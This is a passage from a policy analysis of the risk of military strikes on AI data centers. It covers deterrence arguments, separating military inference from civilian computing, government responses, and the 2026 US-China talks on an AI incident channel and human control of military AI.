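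Hendrycks and his co-authors avoid part of this argument because they want a strike on a dangerous AI project to be a credible threat. A threat to strike a remote campus with few users is easier to believe, which they think should discourage anyone from starting such a project. They compare this to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses and so remained vulnerable to each other. Their advice is consistent, but it relies on the threat working, because a remote location also makes the strike easier to order if the threat fails.

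Nuclear forces suggest that separating military computing from civilian computing need not invite attack. Missile submarines operate far from civilians, and they made war less tempting because no attack could eliminate them. The danger arises when military assets are both separate from civilians and easy to destroy.

Military inference could follow the submarines' example to some extent. It may need only tens of megawatts, and the armed forces could keep copies of their models at several reserved sites with spare capacity. An enemy would then gain little by destroying one site. A frontier training campus is much harder to duplicate because it uses so many expensive chips. The case for separating military inference is therefore fairly strong. Isolating a training campus would spare its neighbors and customers but might make a preventive strike more tempting.

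### What governments and companies have done since the attacks

Most known responses spread or duplicate computing without separating military from civilian work. The UAE is considering smaller, scattered sites, Yandex moved its supercomputers, and Russian companies have looked for backup capacity abroad. EnterpriseAM describes a proposed "data embassy" between India and the UAE, which would keep copies of essential government systems in another country so that they could survive a disaster at home. These measures still help the people who depend on a data center.

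The closest thing to separation is the UAE's idea of storing its most sensitive data, including the military's, inside mountains, but officials had not settled on a plan by September. The Pentagon's next cloud contract remains open to the large commercial providers. An AI "gigafactory" can cost $25 billion. According to Kitson, the European Commission has invited bids for several without saying whether the attacks will affect where they are built.

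The Modern War Institute reports that investors are still funding data centers in Saudi Arabia and Oman, where energy is cheap. Brookings is spending nine months developing a framework for deciding which kinds of AI work the United States should allow in which countries. This suggests that little such policy existed before the bombing started.

### Do the US-China talks cover attacks on data centers?

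*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in New York on September 20, 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks* reported that the American agenda included monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI and asking each country's AI companies to police themselves. The published results of the talks do not mention data centers.

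After President Xi Jinping visited Washington that week, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. The passages from both announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) do not define an incident. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) described the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement.

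After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump also spoke of shared guardrails but gave no details. Neither side has explained how the understanding on military decisions will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Even if both countries follow it, a human commander could still order an attack on a data center.

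The incident channel could be useful after suspected sabotage. If an American training run failed and engineers found foreign code, Washington could ask Beijing about it before retaliating. Beijing might lie, but it could also say that the intruder had been spying, or that it knew nothing about the code and was investigating. The channel would be more useful if the two governments agreed beforehand that an intrusion into a major AI data center counted as an incident. A promise not to bomb such sites would be a much larger step, because it would require discussing how much computing power each country may have. The American side kept even chip export controls out of September's talks.
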